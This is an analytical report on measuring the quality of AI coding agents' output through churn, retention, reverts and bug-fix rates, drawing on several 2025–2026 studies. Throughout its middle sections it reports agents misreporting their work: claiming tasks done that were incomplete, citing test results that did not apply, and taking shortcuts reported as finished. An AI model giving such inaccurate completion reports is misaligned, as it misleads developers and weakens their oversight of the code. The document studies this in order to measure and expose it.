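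Harding acknowledges that churn has many causes and isn't always a sign of bad code, and he lists its relationship with defect rates as a question for future research. Two years after *Coding on Copilot* associated churn with "mistake code", GitClear had not established that its measure of churn predicts defects.

### A different ninefold increase

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers, reports that churn was 861% higher in each team's two quarters of highest AI use than in its two quarters of lowest use. Faros sells software for tracking engineering work, so it has much the same commercial interest as GitClear.

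Faros defines churn as lines deleted divided by lines added in a quarter, regardless of the deleted code's age. If a team adds 1,000 lines and deletes 50 in one quarter, then adds 1,000 and deletes 480 in the next, its churn by this definition rises from 5% to 48%, a factor of 9.6. If all the deleted code was ten years old, the team's two-week churn would be zero in both quarters.

Faros offers three explanations for the rise. Developers may be replacing AI-written code that proved inadequate, teams may finally be replacing old systems, or developers may be returning sooner to improve code they never liked. Faros says it can't tell from its data which is right. GitClear's 2026 study found a fall in revisions to old code, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but that study covers a different set of companies.

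Other figures in the report are more worrying. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, and incidents (failures in running systems) per merged pull request rose by 243%. These increases may reflect a real decline in quality, but the incident figures are hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 58% and merged pull requests per developer by 16%. If both figures described the same teams at a constant size, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36%. Faros presumably combined different groups of teams or averaged each team's ratio.

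Faros also reported only metrics that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so the report may leave out measures of quality that hardly changed. For most teams, the quarters of high AI use were probably also the later ones, so other changes over those two years could have contributed to the results. The report gives a company reason to check its own incident records, but not to expect a threefold increase.

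### Healthy churn and neglected code

High churn can be a sign that a team is working well. A developer might build a rough version of a booking page, watch five customers struggle with it and rewrite half of it the next week. Churn would be 50%, but the customers would have a better page. Early changes can also mean that a job is still in progress, as Rahman and colleagues found for most of the follow-up commits by the agent Devin that they read.

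Low churn may mean that nobody has examined the code. Suppose an agent pushes 1,000 lines, a reviewer finds that 120 of them mishandle refunds, and the developer has the agent rewrite those lines the next day. Churn is 12%, because the agent revised 120 of the original 1,000 lines within two weeks of the push. If the reviewer had approved the code without reading it, churn would have been zero and customers would have found the fault. A target for low churn therefore gives a company's developers a reason to review less.

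Some evidence suggests that reviewers are examining code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzes pull requests from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other pull requests. People continued to review about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, but they left fewer comments per line.

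Reviewers may leave fewer comments on AI-written code without being careless, because it may contain more routine lines that need no comment and automated reviewers may catch small mistakes first. In open-source projects, though, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code they were changing had their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

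To interpret churn, a company needs to know why people revised the code. It can sample 30 churned changes at random each month and record whether each one fixed a mistake, responded to a reviewer, continued unfinished work or followed a change of plan. It should also check how much of the code with no churn had a human reviewer. If churn falls from 6% to 3% while the share of code that people review falls from 90% to 50%, the lower churn is not good evidence that the code has improved.

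### Doubled output and flat reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines reverts, which undo whole changes, at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, within 12 months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

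Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as a slight drift.

The counts can change a lot even when these rates change little. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, from 100 to 310 for every 100 opened in early 2025. About nine of the original 100 went unmerged. If the 85% merge rate applies to the later 310, about 46 of those went unmerged, roughly five times as many.

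A team's revert rate can also fall while its number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that used to open 1,000 pull requests a month, including 20 reverts, would now open 1,800, including 28. Its revert rate would fall from 2% to 1.6%, but it would have to undo eight more changes every month.

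The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If agents had been adding a lot of code that broke as soon as anyone ran it, developers would have had to undo much more of it. He and colleagues also looked for a rise in quick repairs, and found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. This comparison is weak evidence, because the researchers could not tell whether a fix involved the same files.

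Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while new features grew 2.1-fold. Developers may have been using AI to work through a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

A flat revert rate doesn't show that the code is as good as before, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality. Developers revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. AI may make that last decision less common, since a developer who can get a repair from an agent in ten minutes has less reason to undo a whole feature.

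People at this company also had fewer chances to notice faults before the merge. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These reviews may have caught some faults that people missed, but the study didn't test how well they worked.

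A company can learn more from its reverts by recording who found each fault and how long the code had been in use. If colleagues used to find most faults within a day and customers now find them after a month, quality control has worsened even if the revert rate has stayed at 2%.

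## How false completion claims escape these metrics

When an agent reports that its work is finished, the developer has a reason to stop looking for faults. A false report affects acceptance rates, code retention and churn only if it changes the code or what people do with the code, and often it changes neither.

### What happens to the code

Some false claims describe work that the agent never did. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent created a tooltip and reported that it had added it in seven places. In one of those places, a button on a chart, it had imported the tooltip but never used it. Acceptance, retention and churn are measured only on code the agent wrote, so they don't register the missing work. If the developer commits the unused import, that line counts as kept.

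Retention can even rise when the developer notices the false claim. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, of which the developer will keep 65, and falsely claims to have written tests too. The developer asks where the tests are, the agent adds 50 lines of them, and the developer keeps them all. Retention for the task rises from 65% to 77% (115 of 150 lines). An agent that wrote the tests the first time would also have scored 77%.

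Other false claims describe code that exists but doesn't work. If the developer finds out during the session, they often have the agent rewrite it. The rewrite lowers coding efficiency but doesn't affect the code survival rate, which excludes lines that the agent replaced itself. Churn usually doesn't count the rewrite either, because the faulty version never reached the shared repository.

If the developer doesn't notice that the completion claim is false, they commit the faulty code, and every line counts as a success in both rates. The lines later count toward the merge rate, and their post-merge survival time grows until someone traces the fault.

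A developer may also lose patience and discard all of the agent's code. SWE-chat never receives the logs of those sessions, and merge rates leave out attempts that never became pull requests, so neither records the agent's false claim.

### Two agents with the same survival rate

Suppose two agents each complete 100 tasks. Each task ends with 100 lines written by the agent, and users keep 65 of them. Agent A makes five false completion claims and agent B makes 25. Whenever a user catches a false claim about faulty code, the agent replaces 100 lines, and it overwrites nothing else.

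| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about work never done | 2 | 10 |
| False claims that users catch, leading to a rewrite | 2 | 10 |
| False claims about code that users commit | 1 | 5 |
| Lines the agent wrote in total | 10,200 | 11,000 |
| Lines present when the agent finished | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lines users committed | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Code survival rate | 65% | 65% |
| Coding efficiency | 63.7% | 59.1% |

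Agent B makes five times as many false claims, yet the survival rates are identical. Coding efficiency differs by 4.6 percentage points, less than a third of the 15-point rise between the two SWE-chat releases.

Even if a company noticed the gap, it couldn't tell what caused it. An agent that never makes a false claim but adds and removes ten debugging lines in every task also writes 11,000 lines and scores 59.1%. So does an agent whose users change their minds about ten of the tasks and ask for a different design.

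The gap also depends on users catching the false claims. If B's users had missed the ten they caught and still committed the same number of lines, B would have written only 10,000 lines. Its coding efficiency would be 65%, higher than A's, even though 15 false claims would have led to faulty commits instead of five.

### When the user moves on

Some vendors also look at what users write next. Heule and Katz at Cursor, for example, count moving on to the next feature as a sign of satisfaction. A user who believes a false completion claim will also move on, and so be counted as satisfied.

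*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a Qwen Team paper on how to reward coding agents during training, uses more cautious rules. The team collected 125,528 conversations between a company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model then labeled each of the engineers' replies as approving of the assistant's previous work, objecting to it, or neutral. Under its instructions, a reply that simply proceeds with the workflow does not count as approval, and an ambiguous reply should usually be labeled neutral.

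Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Counting neutral replies as approval would suggest that users were satisfied 80% of the time, but only 15% of the replies that expressed a view were positive.

The Qwen Team observes that users typically go straight to their next request when the assistant gets something right, so many neutral replies must follow good work. Others presumably follow work that the user hadn't checked. The labeling model assigned high confidence to 81.8% of its negative labels but to only 18.7% of its neutral ones.

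The rule has exceptions. *The Verification Horizon* elsewhere lists accepting a result and immediately adding a new requirement as an example of implicit approval. In one of its examples of positive replies, a user said that verification had passed and asked for the next set of commands. That reply is good evidence because the user had checked something. A reply such as "Now add a login page" is much weaker evidence, since a user could write it without opening the program.

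### What agents misreport

Yang and colleagues wanted to study false claims whose error was not in doubt, so they started with SWE-chat sessions that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had labeled as containing inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, which gave them 339 claims that they could classify. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100%.

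| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent said "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent announced "All clean" when the output it had kept showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent program without isolating the cause |
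| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy", but the health result was for the old one |

In nearly half of the claims that overstated success (110), the agent had left out part of the job. One user wanted a dropdown list for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the program still built and reported that all the changes were in place. The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

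In 71 claims, the agent had overlooked a condition the code had to handle. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect.

In 56 claims, the agent had completed a step or passed a limited check and took this as proof of a broader result. The three groups overlap very slightly. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, found that it started in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it in the real program. The database repair also belongs in this group, because the agent added setup calls and inferred that the tables would exist.

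These agents had edited real files, and some had run tests that passed. The code from the agent that said "Done" had passed 225 tests, but the changes never reached the pull request the user cared about, which was in a contributor's copy of the project. A company that added test results to its dashboard would still have missed this error, because the tests didn't check whether the changes had reached the pull request.

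### How often reports contain false claims

The admitted claims can't show how common the problem is, because all of them were chosen for being wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked one report from each, whether or not the user had objected. Of the 435 reports, 162 contained at least one unfaithful claim (37.24%, the 37% figure given earlier). Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

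With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the figure by about 4.5 points in either direction. Yang and colleagues also warn that the figure describes only the reports they sampled, not all of SWE-chat. Some sessions had no usable report, and some claims could not be settled from the records. Any unfaithful claims among the unsettled ones would raise the figure.

The 37.24% covers every kind of unfaithful claim, including miscounted files and unsupported explanations, so it isn't the rate of false completion claims. Multiplying it by 69.3% wouldn't give the share of reports that overstate success, partly because one figure is a share of reports and the other is a share of claims.

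The two samples also differ in how the errors were found. The 69.3% describes claims that users challenged and agents admitted, and users probably notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation. Suppose agents make 100 claims that overstate success and 100 other false claims, and users catch 50 of the first kind and 20 of the second. Overstated success then makes up 71% of the claims users caught but only half of all the false claims.

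### The cost of catching one

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the user's challenge in 286 cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised these averages; the medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes. One in ten cases took more than 32 minutes.

Those minutes include the time the agent spent responding and running tools, but exclude the gaps before the developer's next message, when the developer may have been reading the code or restarting a server. The time the developer spent could be much longer or shorter than recorded.

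Some of the work went beyond correcting a sentence. The agent that miscounted a list of to-do files had also saved the wrong total in a project record, so it had to correct the record through a pull request. The agent that had pushed to the wrong repository tried another branch name, which didn't help. It then found the contributor's copy of the repository, pushed the commit there and confirmed that the commit appeared in the pull request.

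Users were also unhappier. A language model labeled 40.3% of their messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% of a random sample of messages from other sessions. The share was still 30.7% after excluding the messages that first challenged a claim. The false claims may not explain the whole difference, because broken software annoys people even when the agent describes it truthfully.

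Telemetry records all this extra work as use of the tool. If each false claim that users catch takes 4.3 more messages, agent A's two add about nine prompts to its 100 tasks, and agent B's ten add 43. A manager who treats prompts per user as a measure of engagement would conclude that developers prefer agent B.

### Objections in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues studied false reports alongside other problems between developers and agents in 20,574 code-editor and command-line sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two reviewers checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

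The agent had misreported its work in 22.58% of these episodes. Only ignoring an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could involve several problems. In over a quarter of the episodes with a false report, the agent had also violated an instruction, for example by failing to meet a requirement it claimed to have met.

The 22.58% figure corresponds to about 3,640 episodes of false reporting and is not the share of sessions that contained one. Even if each episode had happened in a different session, they would cover under 18% of sessions, and some sessions probably had several.

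Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, while the share of objections that concerned false reports grew. That share can grow even as false reports become less common. Suppose developers object 100 times per 1,000 messages, and 20 of the objections concern a false report. If a year later they object 60 times per 1,000 messages, and 15 concern a false report, the share has risen from 20% to 25%, but false reports have become a quarter less common.

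The growth also wasn't statistically significant within either editor or command-line sessions, though the estimated share rose in both. False reports made up 26.66% of command-line episodes and 20.36% of editor episodes, and command-line sessions came mostly from the later months. If those shares stayed fixed at about 27% and 20% while command-line episodes grew from 10% to 60% of the total, the overall share would still rise from 20.7% to 24.2%. The trend is therefore weak evidence that agents' reports are getting worse.

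The study covered only problems that developers mentioned, so it missed faults that they repaired without comment or never discovered. As with commit retention, a fall in objections could mean that agents have improved or that developers are checking less.

Agents seldom corrected themselves without being challenged. The logs showed how a problem was resolved in only 1,504 episodes, since users rarely confirm that something now works. In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it did so unprompted. These figures cover all kinds of problems, not just false completion claims. The true rate of self-correction could be higher, because errors that an agent corrects before the developer notices may never be counted as episodes.

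### The reassuring evidence

Other findings suggest that most agent work goes reasonably well. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of SWE-chat sessions from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or more. These ratings don't seem unusually high, since two people rated 100 sessions by the same method and 88 of those averaged 50 or more.

A score of 50 is a low threshold, however, because under the scoring instructions a session with a known defect or a significant unfinished part can still get 50 to 69. The instructions also treat a user's moving on to a new topic as a good ending, an inference the Qwen Team's rules mostly disallow. If the developer in the database case had believed the agent, thanked it and ended the session, the session could easily have scored above 90.

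The ratings also leave out abandoned sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 65.9, and the share scoring 50 or more from 87.5% to about 79%.

Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions. In the most common failures, the user interrupted before the agent had delivered anything useful, or the agent did work unrelated to the request. Both are easy to see in a transcript. A session in which a false claim of completion fooled the user would probably not be rated this low.

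In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. This is compatible with high success ratings, because a session with five corrections can still end well. The pushback is somewhat reassuring because it shows that many users were paying attention, but most of it isn't evidence of a false claim. Baumann and colleagues also count changes of direction in the middle of a task as pushback, which may partly explain why their figure is more than twice the Qwen Team's 20%.

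Most of the harm Tang and colleagues could observe was minor. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust for the developer. Another 8.4% involved easily reversed damage to code or systems, and only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse.

These were problems that a developer had noticed, often within a few messages, and catching a problem early limits the damage. The logs also end with the session, so they can't show a fault that surfaces months later. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the safety to developers' oversight and doubt that this safety will last as agents work longer without supervision. Their model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

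The lowest estimate comes from Transluce, an AI research organization, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, according to Baumann and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 37% in reports from the same dataset. Baumann and colleagues don't explain what Transluce counted as overselling. If Transluce counted only serious exaggerations of the overall result, both findings could be right.

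Controlled tests can detect false completion claims even when a user wouldn't notice them. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents small projects, each with a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. He ran this test 12 times on each of 14 combinations of model and software. Most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, but Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) did so twice.

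In these 12 runs, no agent disguised a shortcut as finished work, which is good evidence that agents don't do so routinely. It is weaker evidence against occasional false claims, because an agent that made them in 10% of runs would still have a 28% chance of making none in 12. The projects were also small and the instructions only one line long, so agents had less to leave out or misdescribe than they would in a long session.

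Parikh also compared each agent's final message with the commands it had run. He counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did.

The results varied much more when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without pointing out the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code did so in none of its six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Gemini CLI, but in all six when it ran in different software. A company therefore can't assume that a model's reports will be equally reliable in every tool that uses it.

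### Why the rates differ so much

The studies count different things, and each percentage has a different denominator.

| Source | Out of | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes in which developers objected | The agent misreported its work | 22.6% |
| Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues | SWE-chat sessions | The agent oversold its success | 1.8% |
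| Parikh | 12 test runs for each combination | The agent took a shortcut and reported the job as done | None for most combinations |

The same work could produce figures nearly as far apart as these, depending on what an analyst counts. Suppose 100 sessions each end in one report containing six claims, and 30 of the reports contain two false claims each. Then 30% of reports contain a false claim, and 10% of all claims (60 of 600) are false. Suppose also that users object 50 times, and ten of those objections (20%) concern a false claim. If two sessions contain a serious exaggeration of what the agent achieved, an analyst who counts only those will report a rate of 2% of sessions.

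The choice between counting reports and counting claims matters in the real data too. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for their automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they tested it on were unfaithful. The share of unfaithful reports is higher because a report with one false claim among ten counts as unfaithful. The rate per claim therefore matters more to a developer who relies on a single statement, such as "the tests pass", while the rate per report matters more to one who decides whether to merge based on the whole report.

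The 37.2% also doesn't reflect severity. A wrong total in a to-do list and a false statement that a security fix is live each count once, though most companies could tolerate many errors of the first kind and very few of the second. A single percentage is of little use for deciding whether to trust an agent without a breakdown of what the false claims were about.

The samples also differ in age and setting. Tang and colleagues' sessions end in April 2026, while the September release of SWE-chat covers several more months and includes newer agents. Parikh's tests took place in controlled projects, with no developer to catch a mistake or ask a follow-up question. All the real sessions come from developers who made their logs public.

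None of these figures measures the share of false completion claims that developers believed when they committed the code. Agents A and B differ most on this share, which determines how many faults enter the project unnoticed. Developers believed one such claim from Agent A and five from Agent B.

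## How defects stay hidden in retained code

When a developer believes an agent's false claim to have finished a task and commits faulty code, the fault affects post-merge survival and churn only after someone triggers it, traces it to the right lines and edits them. Each step can take months, and some never happen.

### Why discovery takes time

Many faults appear only with unusual input. For example, a database setup routine that breaks on a semicolon inside quoted text might run for three years before it receives one. Automated tests catch the fault only if they include that case, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can easily overlook it in both.

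*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) suggests that untested behavior is common. It examines 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Generated tests showed that 14 of them also changed what the program did on inputs that the projects' own tests never reach. The agents' descriptions didn't mention these differences. The sample is small and some of the differences may be harmless, but the people who merged the code probably didn't know about them. On the main workload, nine of the 30 changes either brought no significant speedup or slowed the program down.

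A defect can take as long to find as it took to cause a visible failure. Suppose an agent adds a faulty rounding rule to a program, and five months later customers complain about wrong totals on their invoices. A developer may rewrite the invoice page twice before finding the rule in another part of the program. The rewrites count as changes to sound code, while the faulty rule's survival time keeps growing.

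### Forty defects in 1,000 changes

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, and 40 of them contain one defect each. Every month, each remaining defect has a 5% chance that someone will find and fix it. After m months, the number still hidden is

hidden defects = 40 × 0.95^m

After three months, about 34 remain, so the team has fixed about six. In that time, developers have modified 300 of the other changes for ordinary reasons, such as adding features. The table compares this team with two others that merge the same amount of code.

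| After three months | 40 defects, 5% monthly chance of discovery | 80 defects, 5% chance | 80 defects, 2.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modifications | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Defects fixed | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| All modifications | 306 | 311 | 306 |
| Defects still hidden | 34 | 69 | 74 |

Doubling the number of defects raises the total number of modifications by less than 2%. This increase would go unnoticed, because chance alone could easily raise or lower the count of 300 ordinary modifications by 14. A two-week churn figure would be even less useful, since the first team would have fixed only about one defect by then. After a year it would have fixed 18, with 22 still in the code.

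Counting fixes separately from other modifications helps distinguish the first team from the second, but not from the third. The third team's code has twice as many defects as the first's, but each is half as likely to be found, so both teams have fixed six. A count of fixes therefore depends on how hard people look for defects and how much they use the code, as well as on how many defects it contains.

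### Repairs that leave the original lines alone

A defect can stay out of the survival figures even after a developer works around it. Suppose an agent writes a function that returns prices in cents, while the rest of the program works in dollars, so a $20 order appears at checkout as $2,000. A developer corrects the displayed price by dividing it by 100 on the checkout page. The function's lines haven't changed, so they still count as surviving, but the function will mislead the next developer who uses it.

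Omissions are even harder to detect, because there is no faulty line to edit. Suppose an agent builds a page that displays the invoice whose number is in the web address, but doesn't add a check that the invoice belongs to the signed-in customer. Customers who follow the normal links see only their own invoices, but a customer who changes the number in the address can see someone else's.

The developer fixes the page by adding three lines that check permission, so all the original lines still count as surviving. The churn rate may fall slightly, because the fix adds three lines to the denominator without revising any recent ones.

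If the first team fixed two of its six defects in other files and one by adding a missing check, only three of its original 40 defects would have led to a change in the merged lines.

### The security scan in SWE-chat

Some faults are visible in code before anyone triggers them. A static analyzer looks for these by comparing the code with known risky patterns, without running the program. Baumann and colleagues ran one, Semgrep, on the versions of SWE-chat projects before and after each commit. They considered only the files the commit changed and counted a finding as introduced if it appeared only in the later version.

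| Who wrote the committed code | Findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines | Coding efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0.12 | 0.04 | Not applicable |
| Developer and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 | 55.9% |
| Agent, more than 99% (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 | 65.0% |

Vibe-coded commits introduced about one security finding for every 2,100 lines, compared with one for every 8,300 lines in human-only commits. A company that judged by retention would have preferred vibe coding to shared work, even though vibe coding introduced three times as many security findings as shared work did.

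In one example, an agent wrote Python code that inserts a name from the user into a command and passes the whole text to the operating system. This works with an ordinary name, so a developer who tries it has no reason to change it. But an attacker could supply a name that contains a second command, such as one that deletes files. The usual fix is to pass the name separately, so the system can't interpret it as a command.

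However, a finding shows only that the code matches a pattern, which doesn't confirm a vulnerability. A third of the findings came from a single rule, which flags automated workflows that identify outside code by a version label, because the code's owner could later attach that label to different code. This risk is real but much less urgent than an open route for an attacker. Another 13% came from a rule about unchecked file paths in JavaScript. The scan can also miss omissions, such as the missing permission check on the invoice page, because a general pattern doesn't specify who should see which invoice.

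The projects and tasks differ too. Someone starting a small web application may leave the whole job to an agent, while someone correcting a calculation in an old program may write the code alone. The web application offers more opportunities for security findings, whoever writes it.

The human-only rate may also be low because some of the added lines were in generated or copied files. The rate across all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so vibe-coded commits can have supplied only a few percent of the added lines, although vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. Human-only commits probably supplied most of the lines. If half of the human-only lines were in generated or copied files and had no findings, the rate for the other half would be 0.24. Vibe-coded commits would then have about twice as many findings per line as that other half, instead of nearly four times as many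 as all human-only lines.

### Agent and human code in the same projects

Defects also stay hidden in human-written code, and they can take just as long to find. A fair comparison needs agent and human code from the same projects, where the users, tests and reviewers are mostly the same.

Xia and Miller made this comparison in 182 open-source repositories, using commits from May 2025 to May 2026. They also ran Semgrep, but accounted for each repository's usual rate of findings and counted only lines of source code. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many security findings per line as people, and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones. These differences are statistically significant but far smaller than the gap in SWE-chat, which suggests that differences between projects or kinds of files explain much of that gap. An older study by Asare and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, did not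 find AI-generated code demonstrably less secure than human code.

Xia and Miller then followed every added line and classified the commit that first changed or removed it. The hazard ratios below compare agent lines with human lines in the same repository and are adjusted for file type.

| Kind of change | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
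| Any corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

Agent lines changed at about the same overall rate as human lines but received more corrective changes. By 180 days after the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. A difference this small is hard to see among all the other changes, and it was partly offset in the total because developers were less likely to restyle agent lines or change them while preparing a release.

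Agent code looks even better without any adjustment. By the end of the study, 75.8% of agent lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human lines. Agent lines were newer on average, so they had less time to change. A dashboard reporting only these percentages would show agents ahead, although their code needed more bug fixes.

Agents introduced more security findings, but the difference in security fixes was not statistically significant. Perhaps nobody has yet found many of the weaknesses, or many of the findings don't matter. The interval for security fixes is also wide enough to include a substantial increase.

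### Do the extra corrections depend on the labels?

Rahman and colleagues repeated the corrective comparison on their own data, and the result depended on how they classified commits. Agent code received fewer corrective changes than human code when they relied mainly on keyword rules (HR 0.68) and more when language models classified the commits (HR 1.37), but neither difference was statistically significant.

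The keyword rules counted the commit that restyled 128 lines of Devin's code as a defect repair because its message begins with "fix:". Two of the three language models classified it as an improvement.

Xia and Miller's classifier was probably better than those keyword rules. It combined file types, message prefixes and keywords, and used a language model when these gave no clear answer. Its agreement with one researcher's labels for 100 commits was 0.94, while Rahman and colleagues' rules scored 0.38 on their own sample.

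Even so, 100 commits may be too few to reveal a bias in how the classifier treats agents' messages. Such a bias would matter because agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines in Xia and Miller's data. In Rahman and colleagues' data, keyword rules labeled 46.9% of agents' modifications as corrective, compared with 33.4% of people's. The language models instead labeled agents' modifications as corrective less often than people's. If Xia and Miller's rules made the same kind of error as the keyword rules, agent code would appear to need more bug fixes than it did.

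Rahman and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of modifications fix a defect in both agent and human code, which is a null result. But their estimate with language-model labels, 1.37, is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49, so the two studies are compatible. Agent code plausibly receives more corrections, but this is not yet well established. A company that sees more bug-fix commits after adopting agents should read a sample of those commits before concluding that its code has become worse.

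### Repairs within 30 days

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, avoided some of this uncertainty by checking whether each repair addressed the original change. For each merged pull request from popular projects in the AIDev dataset, they looked for a later one that was merged within 30 days, was labeled as a fix by AIDev, and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that almost every pull request touches, such as change logs.

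Two of the researchers labeled a sample of these pairs by hand, and a language model labeled the rest. One researcher rechecked 60 of the model's positive labels, and 54 were correct.

Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% were followed by a possible fix within 30 days, but only 4.5% by a verified one. Counting every later fix to the same file as a repair of the agent's code could therefore overstate the repair rate about fivefold.

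Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's needed a verified fix. Within the 218 repositories with pull requests from both, an agent's pull request was about 1.6 times as likely to need one (odds ratio 1.62, confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The odds ratio can be read as a ratio of likelihoods here because fixes were rare.

This is fairly good evidence that agents' work more often needs early repair, but the result could have other explanations. The comparison accounts for the repository but not for the size of the change or the difficulty of the task. Agents also make it easy to open a separate pull request for a small repair. A person might instead include the repair in their next feature, and the study would miss it if AIDev labeled that pull request as a feature.

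The same agent product that wrote the faulty code opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' work, while people opened 27.4% and other agents the rest. The same-product share ranged from 59.2% for Codex to 95.0% for Copilot. The agents didn't necessarily find these faults themselves, because a person may have noticed the fault and asked for the repair. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human work, though not necessarily the same people who had written the faulty code.

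Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. If the chance of discovery stayed constant, as in the invented example, only about a quarter would have come that early. Some early fixes probably followed someone's first real use of a new feature. The remaining defects are likely to be harder to find, so a low fix rate in the second month is weak evidence that few are left.

The study's design also misses some repairs. The table shows which defects would affect line survival and which would count in the 30-day figure, assuming every repair is a pull request labeled as a fix.

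| What happens to the defect | Does an original line change? | Does the 30-day figure include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody triggers it | No | No |
| A developer works around it in another file | No | No |
| A developer adds a missing check to the same file after ten days | No | Yes |
| A developer edits the faulty line after ten days | Yes | Yes |
| A developer edits the faulty line after ten weeks | Yes | No |

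Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums. The same rules apply to human and agent code, so comparing the two can still be fair, unless people take longer to find the defects in one of them or more often repair those defects in other files.

Records from before the merge did little to predict which of the agents' pull requests would later need a fix. Across all projects, those that did had spent slightly less time under review and received slightly fewer review comments and other review activity. The number of commits was a better predictor within a project. Between two pull requests that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A change that took 20 commits is therefore a better candidate for a second look than one that took two.

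### Before and after adopting agents

Comparing code within a project doesn't show whether the project as a whole got better or worse. Agents might introduce more faults but also help developers fix old ones, or they might leave code that makes everyone's later work harder.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 807 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor. According to Xia and Miller's summary (Miller is an author of both papers), development sped up only temporarily, while code complexity and static-analysis warnings rose, stayed high and eventually slowed development. Like GitClear's figures on duplication, these results concern problems that can build up without anyone revising the code.

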